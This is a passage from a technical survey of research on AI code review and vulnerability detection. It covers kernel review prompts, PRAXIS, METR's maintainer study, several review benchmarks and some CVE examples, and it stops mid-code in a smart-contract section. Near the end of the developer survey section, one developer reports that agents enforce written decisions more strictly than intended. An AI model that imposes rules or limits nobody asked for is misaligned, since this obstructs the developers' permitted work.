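Kernel developers have also named situations in which these reviews do badly, such as large sets of patches. Mason (2026), in *AI review prompt updates*, describes splitting big changes into chunks and reviewing each separately. A script first collects the modified functions, the data types and the call graph, so the model does not have to find them. Mason reports that this catches more bugs and often costs less. The drawback is that each task starts without what the model learned in the others. If two files depend on the same function, the model has to study it twice, and a bug that arises only when two chunks are combined may be harder to notice.

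Another weakness is that a model may accept a commit message that is wrong. According to Mason, the prompts are designed to find bugs in a proposed change, not to decide whether the idea behind it is correct. Suppose a message states that two threads can free the same object, and the patch adds a lock to prevent this. A model can confirm that the lock works without checking whether both threads could ever free the object. For patches that respond to syzkaller, a tool that finds crashes by sending the kernel many generated system calls, Mason added extra validation to check that the bug described is real. Sashiko's second stage does not solve the problem either, because it compares the code with the message, and a patch can match a mistaken message.

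Hardware specifications are a third difficulty, because the missing fact may be outside the repository. A driver controls a device by writing numbers to its registers, which are small storage cells inside the device. For example, a network card's manual might require a pause of 10 microseconds between switching on the power and writing the first setting. A driver without the pause compiles and may work on the developer's card, yet fail on a slightly slower one. Sashiko's hardware stage checks register accesses and the order of operations, but it cannot detect the missing pause unless the required length appears in the code, the prompts or the model's training data, and the manual may be confidential. The pause is a domain constraint in the strict sense, since the device's manufacturer set it and reading kernel code would not reveal it.

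Mason's guides can close such gaps only where somebody knows they exist. Coverage is uneven, and Gushchin has asked for more contributions. He thinks a guide need not be long, and that length may even do harm. A short list of concepts that are hard to grasp from the code can uncover bugs and prevent false alarms.

### An agent that does not know what it is missing

In August 2026 Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, tried to obtain this unwritten knowledge without asking the developers. They studied agents that write code rather than judge it, but a reviewer needs the same knowledge to recognise that code is wrong. Their main test, KoCo-Bench, takes functions from specialised AI software and, judging by the published percentages, has 131 tasks. OpenHands, a widely used coding agent, solved 25 of them (19.1%) with the model DeepSeek-V3.2. Giving it the source code of everything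 the correct solution depends on raised the rate only to about 23%. Adding the agent's own summaries of how those dependencies work raised it by a further 4.8% in relative terms.

One failure involved a program that searches a collection of texts before answering a question. It uses the same kind of number lists that Su and colleagues used to pick their snippets. The project puts every question into a fixed template before converting it to numbers, so the texts need the same template. The agent converted the texts without the template, which made the search worse but didn't cause a crash.

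The agent also passed a language model to the search engine without registering the model in a shared directory. Two later parts of the program look up their model there and silently use a default if they find none. The code failed every test. The agent's reasoning log contains no search for either rule and no sign that it suspected it was missing information.

Jiang and colleagues write that the contract appears nowhere in the task description, the function's signature or the source of its dependencies. The repository did contain evidence of it, in the code that wraps the questions and the code that looks in the directory. A developer who had read both could have inferred the rules. In practice, this unwritten project knowledge was also a cross-module dependency, and the agent had no reason to look for it.

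PRAXIS extracts the knowledge by removing the body of an existing function, having the agent rewrite it, and running both versions on the same inputs. The agent gets up to three rounds to correct any differences, and if it still fails, it sees the original. It then writes down what it had misunderstood, when the lesson applies and which code supports it. PRAXIS attaches each lesson to the function concerned. It also follows a graph of calls and data to other functions and attaches the lesson where a model judges it relevant. When an agent later opens or edits one of these functions, the lesson appears automatically. None of the functions used to produce the lessons were in the test.

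| Set-up (all with DeepSeek-V3.2) | Tasks solved (of 131) |
|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25 |
| OpenCollab, the best rival agent | 36 |
| PRAXIS | 42 |
| PRAXIS, lessons taken from reading the code instead of practice | 36 |
| PRAXIS without the graph | 37 |
| PRAXIS, lessons found by text search instead of shown automatically | 37 |

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that direct analysis of source code can recover tacit knowledge, although they conclude that it cannot. The version that took its lessons from reading solved 11 more tasks than plain OpenHands, and practice added another six. An agent could therefore get most of the gain by reading the code and writing down its lessons in an organised way, which fits the history of Mason's guides. The differences between the versions are also small, and their significance test covers the share of unit tests passed, not the number of tasks solved.

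The effect also depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5.5 the number of solved tasks rose from 21 to 56, but with Qwen3.6-Plus only from 34 to 36. The GPT-5.5 result is some evidence that stronger models still lack this knowledge and can use it once they have it. However, GPT-5.5 started below the older DeepSeek model, which is odd. It may work poorly with OpenHands, and that could explain part of the improvement. On a separate set of bug repairs in scientific software, PRAXIS raised the share of solved problems from 27.2% to 31.2%.

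Two engineers examined 75 of the lessons. About a third were what Jiang and colleagues call business rules, such as a project's conventions for scoring results. Most of the rest concerned how to call the project's functions and what those functions assume about their inputs. On average, the engineers rated the lessons 4.28 out of 5 for truthfulness, but only 3.62 for how well the cited evidence supported them. Stoakes's worry about subtle errors applies here too, since nobody asks a maintainer about these lessons before an agent receives them.

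### Patches that pass the tests and fail with the maintainers

PRAXIS counts a solution as correct when it passes the tests, but maintainers ask for more. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

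The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the reported problem, and others solved it but broke something else. Both are functional failures that the tests missed. Other patches worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's standards. Only this last group was clearly rejected over conventions, so the overall rejection rate overstates how often unwritten standards were to blame.

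The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests and still didn't do what they were meant to do. With Claude Opus 4, many cases that had failed the tests now failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved that quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models. Later models may have narrowed the gap further.

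Maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Some of this may be due to the artificial set-up, in which they reviewed old problems without their usual automatic checks. But the rejections also suggest that standards differ between reviewers or change over time, so a guide that taught a model one maintainer's preferences would still lead to disagreements with another. METR does not treat the rejection of the models' patches as proof that the models couldn't do better, because each had a single attempt. A human newcomer would normally receive the objection as a comment, learn the rule and send a corrected patch.

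## Reviewing pull requests with more of the repository in view

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, March 2026) tested eight language models on reviewing pull requests, and all eight scored lower when the prompt contained code from the files involved as well as the change itself. From the change alone, the models found 21 to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. (The abstract puts the lower end at 15%, but no model in the results is below 21%.) The extra code should have helped, since many facts that decide whether a change is correct lie outside the changed lines.

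The benchmark consists of 350 pull requests from 65 open-source projects, mostly in Python. Kumar picked projects whose reviewers discuss the code in some depth and dropped pull requests where AI tools had written more than 30% of the comments. The models reviewed 100 of the 350.

### Three amounts of context

Each model reviewed every pull request three times, with a different fixed context each time. Context lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that models read. A thousand tokens of code is very roughly a hundred lines.

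- **Change only (2,000 tokens):** the title and description, a short summary written by a language model, and the diff, which lists the added and removed lines.
- **With file code (2,200 tokens):** also the functions around the changed lines and, for some languages, a note on how configuration settings reach the code.
- **With tests (2,500 tokens):** also an outline of the tests, keeping function names and assertions but not the rest.

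The program that built these contexts also followed import statements to find related files, and could include 100 to 300 tokens from them. The largest context is only about 250 lines of text, though Kumar likens it to a developer having the whole repository open in an editor.

The models often did not see even the whole change, so they could not find problems in the missing parts. The diff was limited to four files and about 1,200 tokens, while the median pull request changes six files.

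The added code may have made this worse. The program allotted 400 to 800 tokens to the file code, yet the prompt grew by only about 200, so the new material may have pushed out part of the diff. The file code also came from the version before the change, so a prompt could contain the old form of a function next to the lines that replaced it.

### How comments became scores

Kumar asked each model for four to six issues per pull request. GPT-5.2 then compared these issues with the human comments. It labelled an issue "confirmed" if a human had raised the same underlying problem, "plausible" if it was correct but no human had mentioned it, and "fabricated" if it described code or a bug that did not exist. A program paired the confirmed issues with human comments, so that each human comment counted at most once.

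The program then tried again to match the leftover issues. It measured how similar two comments were in wording, added 0.15 if they concerned the same file, and accepted pairs that reached 0.30. Two comments on the same file therefore needed a similarity of only 0.15, so they could be matched even if they described different problems.

| Model | Human issues found, change only | Score, change only | Score with file code | Score with tests | Fabricated comments |
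|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.2% | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 31.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 | 34.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30.5% | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 | 22.7% |
| Mistral Small | 25.7% | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3% | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 19.3% |
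| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 35.3% |

The score combines several measures, including recall (weighted 0.40) and precision (0.25), with deductions for fabricated and repeated comments. The published results give the share of issues found for only the smallest context, so it is unclear whether the models found fewer issues with more context or just made up more comments. The two Mistral models also recovered a little when the tests were added, so the decline was not as steady as Kumar describes.

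Most of the drop came from issues labeled as requiring the code around the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.22 on these with the change alone and 0.10 when it also received the surrounding code. But with the change alone, it scored lower (0.18) on issues visible in the changed lines, which is odd if the other issues required code it hadn't seen. The labels depend on where the human reviewer's comment was attached, which may be a poor guide to what the reviewer had to read.

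Kumar concludes that models struggle to keep their attention on the changed lines, and advises teams to show them only the diff. That explanation may be right, but a shortened diff or confusion caused by old code could also explain the results. The experiment also did not test models that choose what to read.

### What human reviewers leave out

Human comments are a poor answer key because reviewers miss things too. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026), GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, fully matched only 45 of 447 human comments (10%), or 103 (23%) counting partial matches. The researchers then read 292 of its other comments and felt able to judge 269. They considered 115 of these (43%) meaningful and 68 (25%) wrong or irrelevant. The rest were generic remarks.

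One of the meaningful comments pointed to a real bug that the human reviewers had missed. In simplified form, the code was:

```python
if len(renewed) > 16_000:
    renewed = renewed[:16_000]
if len(failed) > 16_000:
    renewed = failed[:16_000]
```

The last line should shorten `failed` but overwrites `renewed`. In SWE-PRBench, reporting such a bug would count as "plausible", which would lower the model's precision and add nothing to its recall.

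SWE-PRBench also has no human baseline. Kumar suggests, based on older literature, that a second human reviewer might find 50 to 70% of the issues the first one found, but has not measured this, so the comparison with human experts is a guess.

Crupi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 Turbo matched fewer human comments when given all the files in a pull request instead of one. This agrees with Kumar's result, although both results could differ with current models.

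### Adding the missing issues

In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a more complete list of the issues that a reviewer should find. They took 200 pull requests in ten programming languages and had a language model condense the review discussions into 391 issues. Six models then reviewed the same pull requests through two review systems, producing 2,145 comments. At least two of 80 engineers checked each comment, and a core team of six settled disagreements. This added 1,114 issues, for a total of 1,505.

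The longer key is probably still far from complete. The six models together raised only 31 of the 391 human issues. Of the 1,145 issues that any model raised, 1,027 (90%) were each raised by only one model. That is an average of about 170 per model, so a seventh model would probably have added many more.

The key also favours the models that helped to write it, which include all five that Zhang and colleagues went on to test. They tested each model in four set-ups, always with the title and description of the pull request:

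- no added code
- three snippets chosen by BM25, a standard formula for matching words
- three snippets chosen by embedding, the number lists that Su and colleagues used to select code for their decision records
- Claude Code, an agent that can run commands and open any file it likes

The published table attaches the BM25 results to the wrong models, as recall figures elsewhere in the paper show. With those rows corrected, the F1 scores are:

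| Model | No added code | BM25 | Embedding | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 16.0% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | 14.6% | 13.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 14.0% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.7% | 10.0% | 8.9% | 6.7% |

In the corrected figures, adding three snippets changed every model's F1 by less than one point, up or down. This doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that the choice of retrieval method matters a great deal and that the best method differs by model.

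Running the models as agents in Claude Code made a much bigger difference. Claude's precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, while its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. The other four models also found far fewer issues (3 to 5%), but their precision reached only 10 to 15%. Claude Code was built for Claude, which may explain some of the gap.

It is hard to say how much of Claude's gain came from reading the repository, because the agents were also told to skip style, general quality concerns and anything they were not certain of. The other set-ups explicitly asked for comments on maintainability and readability, which account for 626 of the 1,505 issues in the key (42%). An agent that followed its instructions would have missed most of those 626.

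The engineers also recorded how much a reviewer would have to see to raise each issue. The diff was enough for 754 issues, 518 required the whole file, and 233 required other files or the pull request description. Without any added code, Claude still found 38.6% of this last group, compared with 45.8% of the issues visible in the diff.

One explanation is that a model can suspect a problem without being able to check whether it is real. For example, a reviewer who saw only the shop's `instalment` function would warn about division by zero even if every caller guarded against it. Claude's precision of 8.7% fits this explanation, although some of the comments counted as wrong surely pointed to real issues missing from the key.

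### An import that was probably there

One published case comes from Nextcloud, a file-sharing system written in PHP. The patch replaced an old way of reading settings with a call that mentions `IConfig`, a name that a PHP file normally has to import near the top. A BM25 search of the repository for relevant code returned a rule for plural forms from a translation file, the fragment `function()` and the number `33319:`.

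Claude commented that the import was missing, then told the developer to add it "if not already present". According to the paper, this comment was wrong. The line numbers in the diff show that the patch had already made the file one line longer above this point, very likely by adding the import.

The search failed because it did not return the top of the file under review, which an agent could have opened. Zhang and colleagues blame the irrelevant snippets for Claude's mistake, but nothing in them suggests a missing import, and Claude could easily have made the same mistake without them.

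In another case, the verdict itself looks wrong. The code contained this condition:

```python
if ty.lower().find("cha"):
```

Python's `find` returns the position of a match, or −1 if there is none, and Python treats every number except 0 as true. The condition is therefore true for `int` (−1) and `varchar` (3), but false for `char` (0). Claude pointed out the faulty logic, but Zhang and colleagues present its comment as an example of an agent inventing problems.

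### Known defects and useful comments

In *CR-Bench-v2*, published in November 2026, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues built the answer key from bugs that developers had later fixed, rather than from review comments. They traced each bug to the pull request that had last changed the faulty lines, and the reviewer being tested has to find it there. Human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs, as in Gushchin's test of Sashiko, which used the same kind of key.

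The tracing is imperfect. The last pull request to touch a line may only have reformatted it, or the line may have become wrong later because other code changed. So some of the bugs may have been impossible to find in the pull request under review.

The tests covered 174 bugs in 11 Python projects. Four models reviewed each pull request in a single pass, and then in a set-up where they criticised their own review and looked for bugs they had missed. The researchers also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. Three other models judged the comments, and the figures are averages over these judges:

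| System | Known defects found, single pass | Known defects found, with self-criticism | Useful comments, with self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 61.2% |

Even the best systems found only about a third of the known defects, although the two GPT-5 models found nearly half of the most severe ones with self-criticism. Neither set-up ran code or used tools. The models saw only the title, description and diff, and could not open other files. Agents with access to the repository might do better, as might newer models.

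Gemini Code Assist found 8.1% of the known defects, yet 78.0% of its comments were useful. The two figures are compatible because one is a share of pull requests and the other a share of comments. Suppose it wrote 200 comments on the 174 pull requests:

| Type of comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Names the known defect | 14 |
| Makes another valid point | 142 |
| Noise | 44 |
| Total | 200 |

Then 156 of the 200 comments (78%) are useful. If the 14 hits are on different pull requests, the agent has found 14 of 174 known defects, or about 8%. A reviewer that made one sensible remark about naming on every pull request would reach 100% usefulness without finding any known defects.

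The 78.0% share of useful comments is also much less certain than the 8.1% detection rate. Depending on the judge, the share was 58%, 78% or 98%, while the detection rate only varied between 7.5% and 8.6%. The judges were instructed to label a comment as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful.

Small changes to these instructions had large effects. GPT-5.4 rated 99.1% of GPT-5.2's single-pass comments as useful with one prompt, but only 35.4% with a prompt meant to be more lenient. The detection rate for the same comments fell much less, from 31.0% to 23.6%.

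### What developers see in practice

Benchmarks like these do not show how often missing knowledge causes trouble in daily work. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. One part of the survey asked how often certain problems occurred with AI reviews. The published percentages are the shares of respondents who met a problem about half the time or more:

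| Problem with AI reviews | Respondents who met it at least half the time |
|---|---|
| The comments missed important issues | 54% |
| The comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| The AI lacked implicit project knowledge | 32% |
| The AI did not take account of code or documentation beyond the pull request | 28% |

The 32% is the share of developers who regularly ran into this problem, not the share of AI comments that were wrong for lack of project knowledge. The other developers ran into it sometimes or never. The figures also depend on what developers noticed, and a reviewer who doesn't know a rule won't notice that the AI has overlooked it.

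Of the developers asked, 78% said that AI review had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said that it had made them worse. Many had also tried to supply the missing knowledge: 55% had used or seen reusable instructions describing a team's or repository's expectations, and 46% had given the AI access to more code or documentation.

However, one developer told Newman and colleagues that once decisions are written down, agents sometimes stick to ones that "were never intended to be that strict".

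## Finding vulnerabilities whose cause lies in another function

Known vulnerabilities provide a cleaner test than pull requests of whether extra code helps a model judge a function, because nobody knows everything that is wrong with a pull request. Each known vulnerability comes with a repair, so researchers can test the model on the function before and after the repair, with or without the surrounding code, including the function's callers (the functions that call it) and callees (the functions it calls).

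### A function that looks unsafe until someone reads two others

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, discuss a flaw with the number CVE-2017-7875 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The function `enl_ipc_get` receives a message in pieces of up to 12 characters and joins them together. In simplified form:

```c
static unsigned short len = 0;
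len += strlen(buff);
message = erealloc(message, len + 1);
strcat(message, buff);
```

The third line requests enough memory for the message so far, and the fourth appends the new piece. The flaw is in the first line. An `unsigned short` usually holds numbers only up to 65,535 and then starts again from zero. After 5,461 full pieces, `len` is 65,532. The next piece should raise it to 65,544 but instead sets it to 8, so the program reserves 9 bytes and then writes outside them. The repair changes the type to `size_t`, which can hold far larger numbers.

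The flaw is visible in the function itself, but the repaired version is harder to judge. When memory runs out, C's standard `realloc` returns a null pointer, an address that points to nothing, and `strcat` would then crash. Given only the repaired function, GPT-4o assumed that `erealloc` could fail in the same way and reported a vulnerability. The callee looks roughly like this:

```c
void *erealloc(void *ptr, size_t n) {
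    void *p = realloc(ptr, n);
    if (p == NULL)
        eprintf("realloc failed");
    return p;
}
```

GPT-4o was wrong because `eprintf` also calls `exit(2)`, which ends the program, so `strcat` never receives a null pointer. A reader could miss this because the name `eprintf` suggests a function that only prints an error. The `exit(2)` line is two calls away from the function under review, so a tool that supplied only direct callees would leave it out.

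GPT-4o also judged the faulty version, this time with both callees included. It correctly answered "vulnerable", but its reason was that the function reads 12 characters without checking that the sender supplied that many. According to Li, Xu and colleagues, the program can rely on getting 12, though nothing in the code GPT-4o saw shows this. A test that checks only the verdict would count the answer as a success.

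Other functions look safe on their own, and the vulnerability is visible only in the code that calls them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, give the example of `put_busid_priv` in a Linux driver, which releases a lock on the record it receives. Some of the driver's error-handling code calls it with a null pointer, which crashes the kernel.

Sometimes it is not clear which function is at fault. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, that reports success but gives its caller a null pointer, which the caller then uses without checking. A null pointer can be a valid way to signal that there is no value, provided the caller checks for it. The bug comes from the combination of the two functions, so there is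 no clear answer to whether either one is vulnerable on its own.

### Two paired tests from early 2025

JitVul, a paired test from March 2025, covers 879 known vulnerabilities. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, compared three set-ups. The model saw the function alone, or the function with the five callers and callees whose wording was most similar to it, or it worked as an agent that could look up callers, callees and their code. The table shows how often it judged both versions correctly, with a plain prompt and with the best of four prompts:

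| Set-up | GPT-4o-mini, plain | GPT-4o-mini, best | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 3.4% | 11.8% | 1.0% | 17.6% |
| With five callers and callees | 2.1% | 7.3% | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| Agent | 12.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% |

Random guessing would correctly label both functions in 25% of pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, more than any set-up in the table. Yildiz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents are better at telling the two apart. In some set-ups without an agent, the models called over 90% of functions vulnerable, so they rarely gave the two functions in a pair different answers. The agents varied their answers more, which alone produces more correct pairs, even if the answers have nothing to do with the flaw. It also produces more pairs in which both answers are wrong.

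The other published results fit this explanation. Reversed pairs typically increased along with correct pairs, and precision stayed around 50% for every method, which means there were about as many false alarms as real finds. Each pair in which the model flagged both versions adds one false alarm and one real find, so the numbers of correct and reversed pairs must also have been about equal. The agents may therefore have been little better than the other set-ups at recognising the flaws.

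Judging both the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function correctly doesn't prove that an agent used information from other functions. In one example, `daemon_msg_open_req` opened whatever source a network message named, even a web address, and the repair added a check that rejects web addresses. The agent read the caller and judged both versions correctly. However, it described the flaw only as poor input validation, and it judged the repaired version safe because of the check in that function itself, so reading the caller may have contributed nothing.

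CORRECT, a test published by Li, Xu and colleagues in April 2025, also considers the model's reasons. They gave 13 models 400 pairs. When the models saw only the function and only their verdicts counted, most had an accuracy of 50 to 55%, which is about chance. With added context and a check of the reasons, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% and judged 37% of pairs correctly. Larger models also did clearly better than smaller ones in this setting. They weren't clearly better with the function alone, which makes sense because even a more capable model can't know what `eprintf` does without seeing it.

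The researchers conclude that missing context had made models look worse than they were. The example of `erealloc` supports this, but the rise from about 50% to 67% doesn't measure the effect of context alone, because the test changed in other ways too:

- A program that knew where the flaw was had selected the code connected to it and marked the relevant statements with a comment. Nobody looking for an unknown flaw could do this.
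- The model had to name the real flaw in the faulty version, which made the test harder.
- In the repaired version, only an alarm about the original flaw counted as a mistake. If the model complained about something else, the researchers told it to ignore that and look again, up to four times.

The last rule is reasonable, because the other complaint may be correct or may result from the model still lacking information. But it means the precision of nearly 80% reflects only false alarms about one known flaw. Recall was only about 50% for the best models, even when they were given the relevant code.

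In most of the remaining false alarms, the model noticed the repair but judged it insufficient. Li, Xu and colleagues examined 37 cases in which one of two DeepSeek models wrongly rejected repaired code and the other did not. They found this pattern in 29 of them.

### Selecting the context

In practice, someone has to choose the context without knowing what the flaw is. In February 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues first tried the simplest method, adding callers, callees and global variables unaltered. They tested CodeBERT and UniXcoder, two small models from before ChatGPT, on three collections in which half of the functions were faulty. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence about current models because the function and its context had to fit into 1,024 tokens together, so a long function left almost no room for context.

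Their own system, CPRVul, selects the context in three steps:

1. A static analyser builds a graph of the program and finds the function's callers, callees and global variables.
2. GPT-4.1 writes a short security profile of each, such as where a caller's data comes from or whether a callee copies memory without checking its size.
3. GPT-4.1 rates how relevant each profile is to the function, and the system keeps the highest-rated ones that fit.

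The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, to explain its verdicts. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations for the training examples with the repair and the description of the flaw in front of it. In the test, Qwen saw only the function and the selected context. The table shows accuracy for the version with 32 billion parameters, and a coin would score 50%:

| Collection | UniXcoder, function alone | CPRVul | CPRVul without selection | CPRVul without training to reason |
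|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 56.7% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 52.5% |
| TitanVul | 63.7% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 52.4% |
| CleanVul | 58.2% | 64.9% | 62.5% | 52.4% |

CPRVul beat UniXcoder by 7 to 11 points, but it uses a much larger model, so the last two columns are more informative. Selecting the context added only about two points, while training the model to reason added 12 to 21. The version without selection apparently still received the raw context. If so, none of these results shows how well the trained model would have done with the function alone, and the value of context itself remains unknown.

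Li, Zhang and colleagues also report that the method helps most with access-control flaws and is weak on double frees, where a program releases the same memory twice. The first claim has some support, as correct verdicts on one group of 48 access-control functions rose from 25 to 38. The second rests on results from TitanVul, where correct verdicts on double frees fell from 20 to 18 out of 29, but in PrimeVul they rose from 12 to 15 out of 24.

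### A test without sound code

In April 2026, Lira and colleagues reported that callers and callees do not consistently help and sometimes do harm. They tested four inexpensive models on 509 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python. Some functions had no callers or callees that their program could find, so the fairest comparison uses only functions that a model judged both ways. The table shows the share that it called vulnerable:

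| Model | Function alone → with callees | Function alone → with callers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% → 97.9% | 96.8% → 97.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% → 95.5% | 99.3% → 96.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6% → 84.2% | 87.8% → 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73.8% → 54.0% | 70.6% → 69.2% |

Only two of these eight changes were statistically significant: the drop for GPT-4.1 Mini with callees and the drop for GPT-5 Mini with callers.

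Lira and colleagues state openly that every function in their test was vulnerable, so precision was 1 and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Over all the functions it judged alone, Gemini 3 Flash had an accuracy of 0.9853 and an F1 score of 0.9926. These scores are far higher than those in the other studies, but with precision fixed at 1, the F1 score follows directly from the recall of 0.9853.

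The study therefore shows whether additional code makes a model flag faulty functions more or less often, but not whether it helps the model tell faulty functions from repaired ones. Suppose that adding the callers made a model stop flagging 10 of 100 faulty functions and 60 of 100 repaired ones. The model would be much better at telling the two apart, but this test would record only the 10 new misses.

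Some models flag most of the functions they are given. When Li, Zhang and colleagues gave the full-size GPT-4.1 single functions from PrimeVul, it flagged 83% of the faulty ones. Its precision of 51% implies that it flagged about 79% of the sound ones too.

There is some evidence that the models in the April study weren't simply flagging everything. One person checked 986 explanations that the models wrote when shown only the function, and found that 928 (94%) gave the right type of flaw, location and cause. However, these flaws are public and may have been in the models' training data, as Lira and colleagues acknowledge. It is also odd that GPT-4.1 Mini got full marks for correctness on 91% of its explanations, although it had called only 76% of the functions vulnerable.

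### Why the results on context differ

Much of the apparent conflict probably comes from averaging over very different flaws. Lira and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 24.3% of vulnerabilities in real projects involve several functions. Their own program looked for functions with callers or callees, but almost every function has some, and its flaw may not depend on them. JitVul does not record how many of its flaws depend on other functions.

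Suppose that 24 of 100 flaws depend on other functions, and that context raises a model's success rate on these from 50% to 75%, so it finds six more. If the same context distracts the model and lowers its success rate on the other 76 by 8 percentage points, it finds about six fewer of those, and the overall rate stays about the same. A study that reported the two groups separately would show a large gain on the first and a small loss on the second.

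The relevance of context seems to matter more than its amount. CORRECT's models did better than earlier tests had suggested, even though they received about 13,000 tokens of context on average, compared with the roughly 2,300 that callers or callees added to a C function in the April study. This is because CORRECT's program was given the flaw and could follow the code connected to it. CPRVul had to estimate what was relevant, and its selection added only about two points.

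An agent can in principle avoid the guessing by fetching what it needs. If it sees `erealloc`, it has an obvious reason to look up what that function does, which leads it to `eprintf`. A rule that picks the five most similar functions can't look things up step by step like this. But nothing in `put_busid_priv` prompts a lookup, so an agent finds that flaw only if it habitually checks what callers pass in, which takes far more reading. JitVul's results are weak evidence that fetching helps, and they come from GPT-4o and its smaller version, both old models by late 2026. None of the other three studies tested agents.

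Results for single functions also don't carry over directly to whole changes. The models here only had to answer yes or no about one complete function, whereas in SWE-PRBench, where scores also fell with more code, they had to find every issue in a pull request. But a reviewer of a whole change can report that two functions don't fit together, as in libgit2, while a model in these tests has to label one of them vulnerable.

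### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI-assisted audits have found serious vulnerabilities despite models' poor scores on tests like these. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for critical flaws in the language itself. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to a news report called *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). In a report of the same name from the security company Wiz, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) write that attackers could take over a server without logging in. At least one of the flaws affects every PHP version of the past decade.

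*AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in the discovery. That model is much stronger than any in the four studies, which probably explains part of the difference. An audit is also an easier task in several ways.

First, an audit can run the model on the same code many times. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw each time it reads the code. It would be almost useless as a judge of that function, but it would have a 92% chance of noticing the flaw at least once in 50 independent attempts. Repetition helps less if the model lacks the same fact every time, because the attempts are then not independent.

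Second, auditors can test a suspicion by running the code. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers using AI turned a bug that had stumped human developers for two years into working attacks within two weeks. A working attack proves the flaw is real, even if the model's reasoning was poor. The models in the four studies could not run any code.

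People also remove many of the false alarms before anyone counts the successes. In June 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits and OpenAI started a programme to audit open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in 19 projects in the first week, but warns that models produce a "firehose" of findings, including plausible false alarms. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review the findings first. The number of bugs found doesn't show how many sound functions the models wrongly suspected or how many faulty ones they missed. Gushchin's test of Sashiko on known kernel bugs also did not measure the false alarm rate.

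A model that has to decide whether to approve each function needs low rates of both false positives and false negatives. Failing to find a working attack doesn't confirm that a function is safe, because the model may not have read a caller that passes the function a null pointer.

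## Judging business rules in smart contracts

Some errors are errors only because of what the program is for, unlike a null-pointer crash, which is a bug in almost any program. Some of the most expensive of these errors occur in smart contracts. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared public ledger such as Ethereum, and it can hold and pay out money without anyone approving the payment. Developers have to find mistakes early because, according to *Wake 5* (2026), they cannot change the contract once it is running.

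Conventional analysers look for known programming errors in smart contracts, such as arithmetic overflow. But the largest losses tend to come from missing checks and flawed financial logic, according to earlier studies cited in *LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### A deposit that buys too little

Take an invented fund that pools its customers' money and gives them shares in return. After the first deposit, it handles each new one like this:

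```solidity
function deposit(uint256 amount) external {
    uint256 held = token.balanceOf(address(this));
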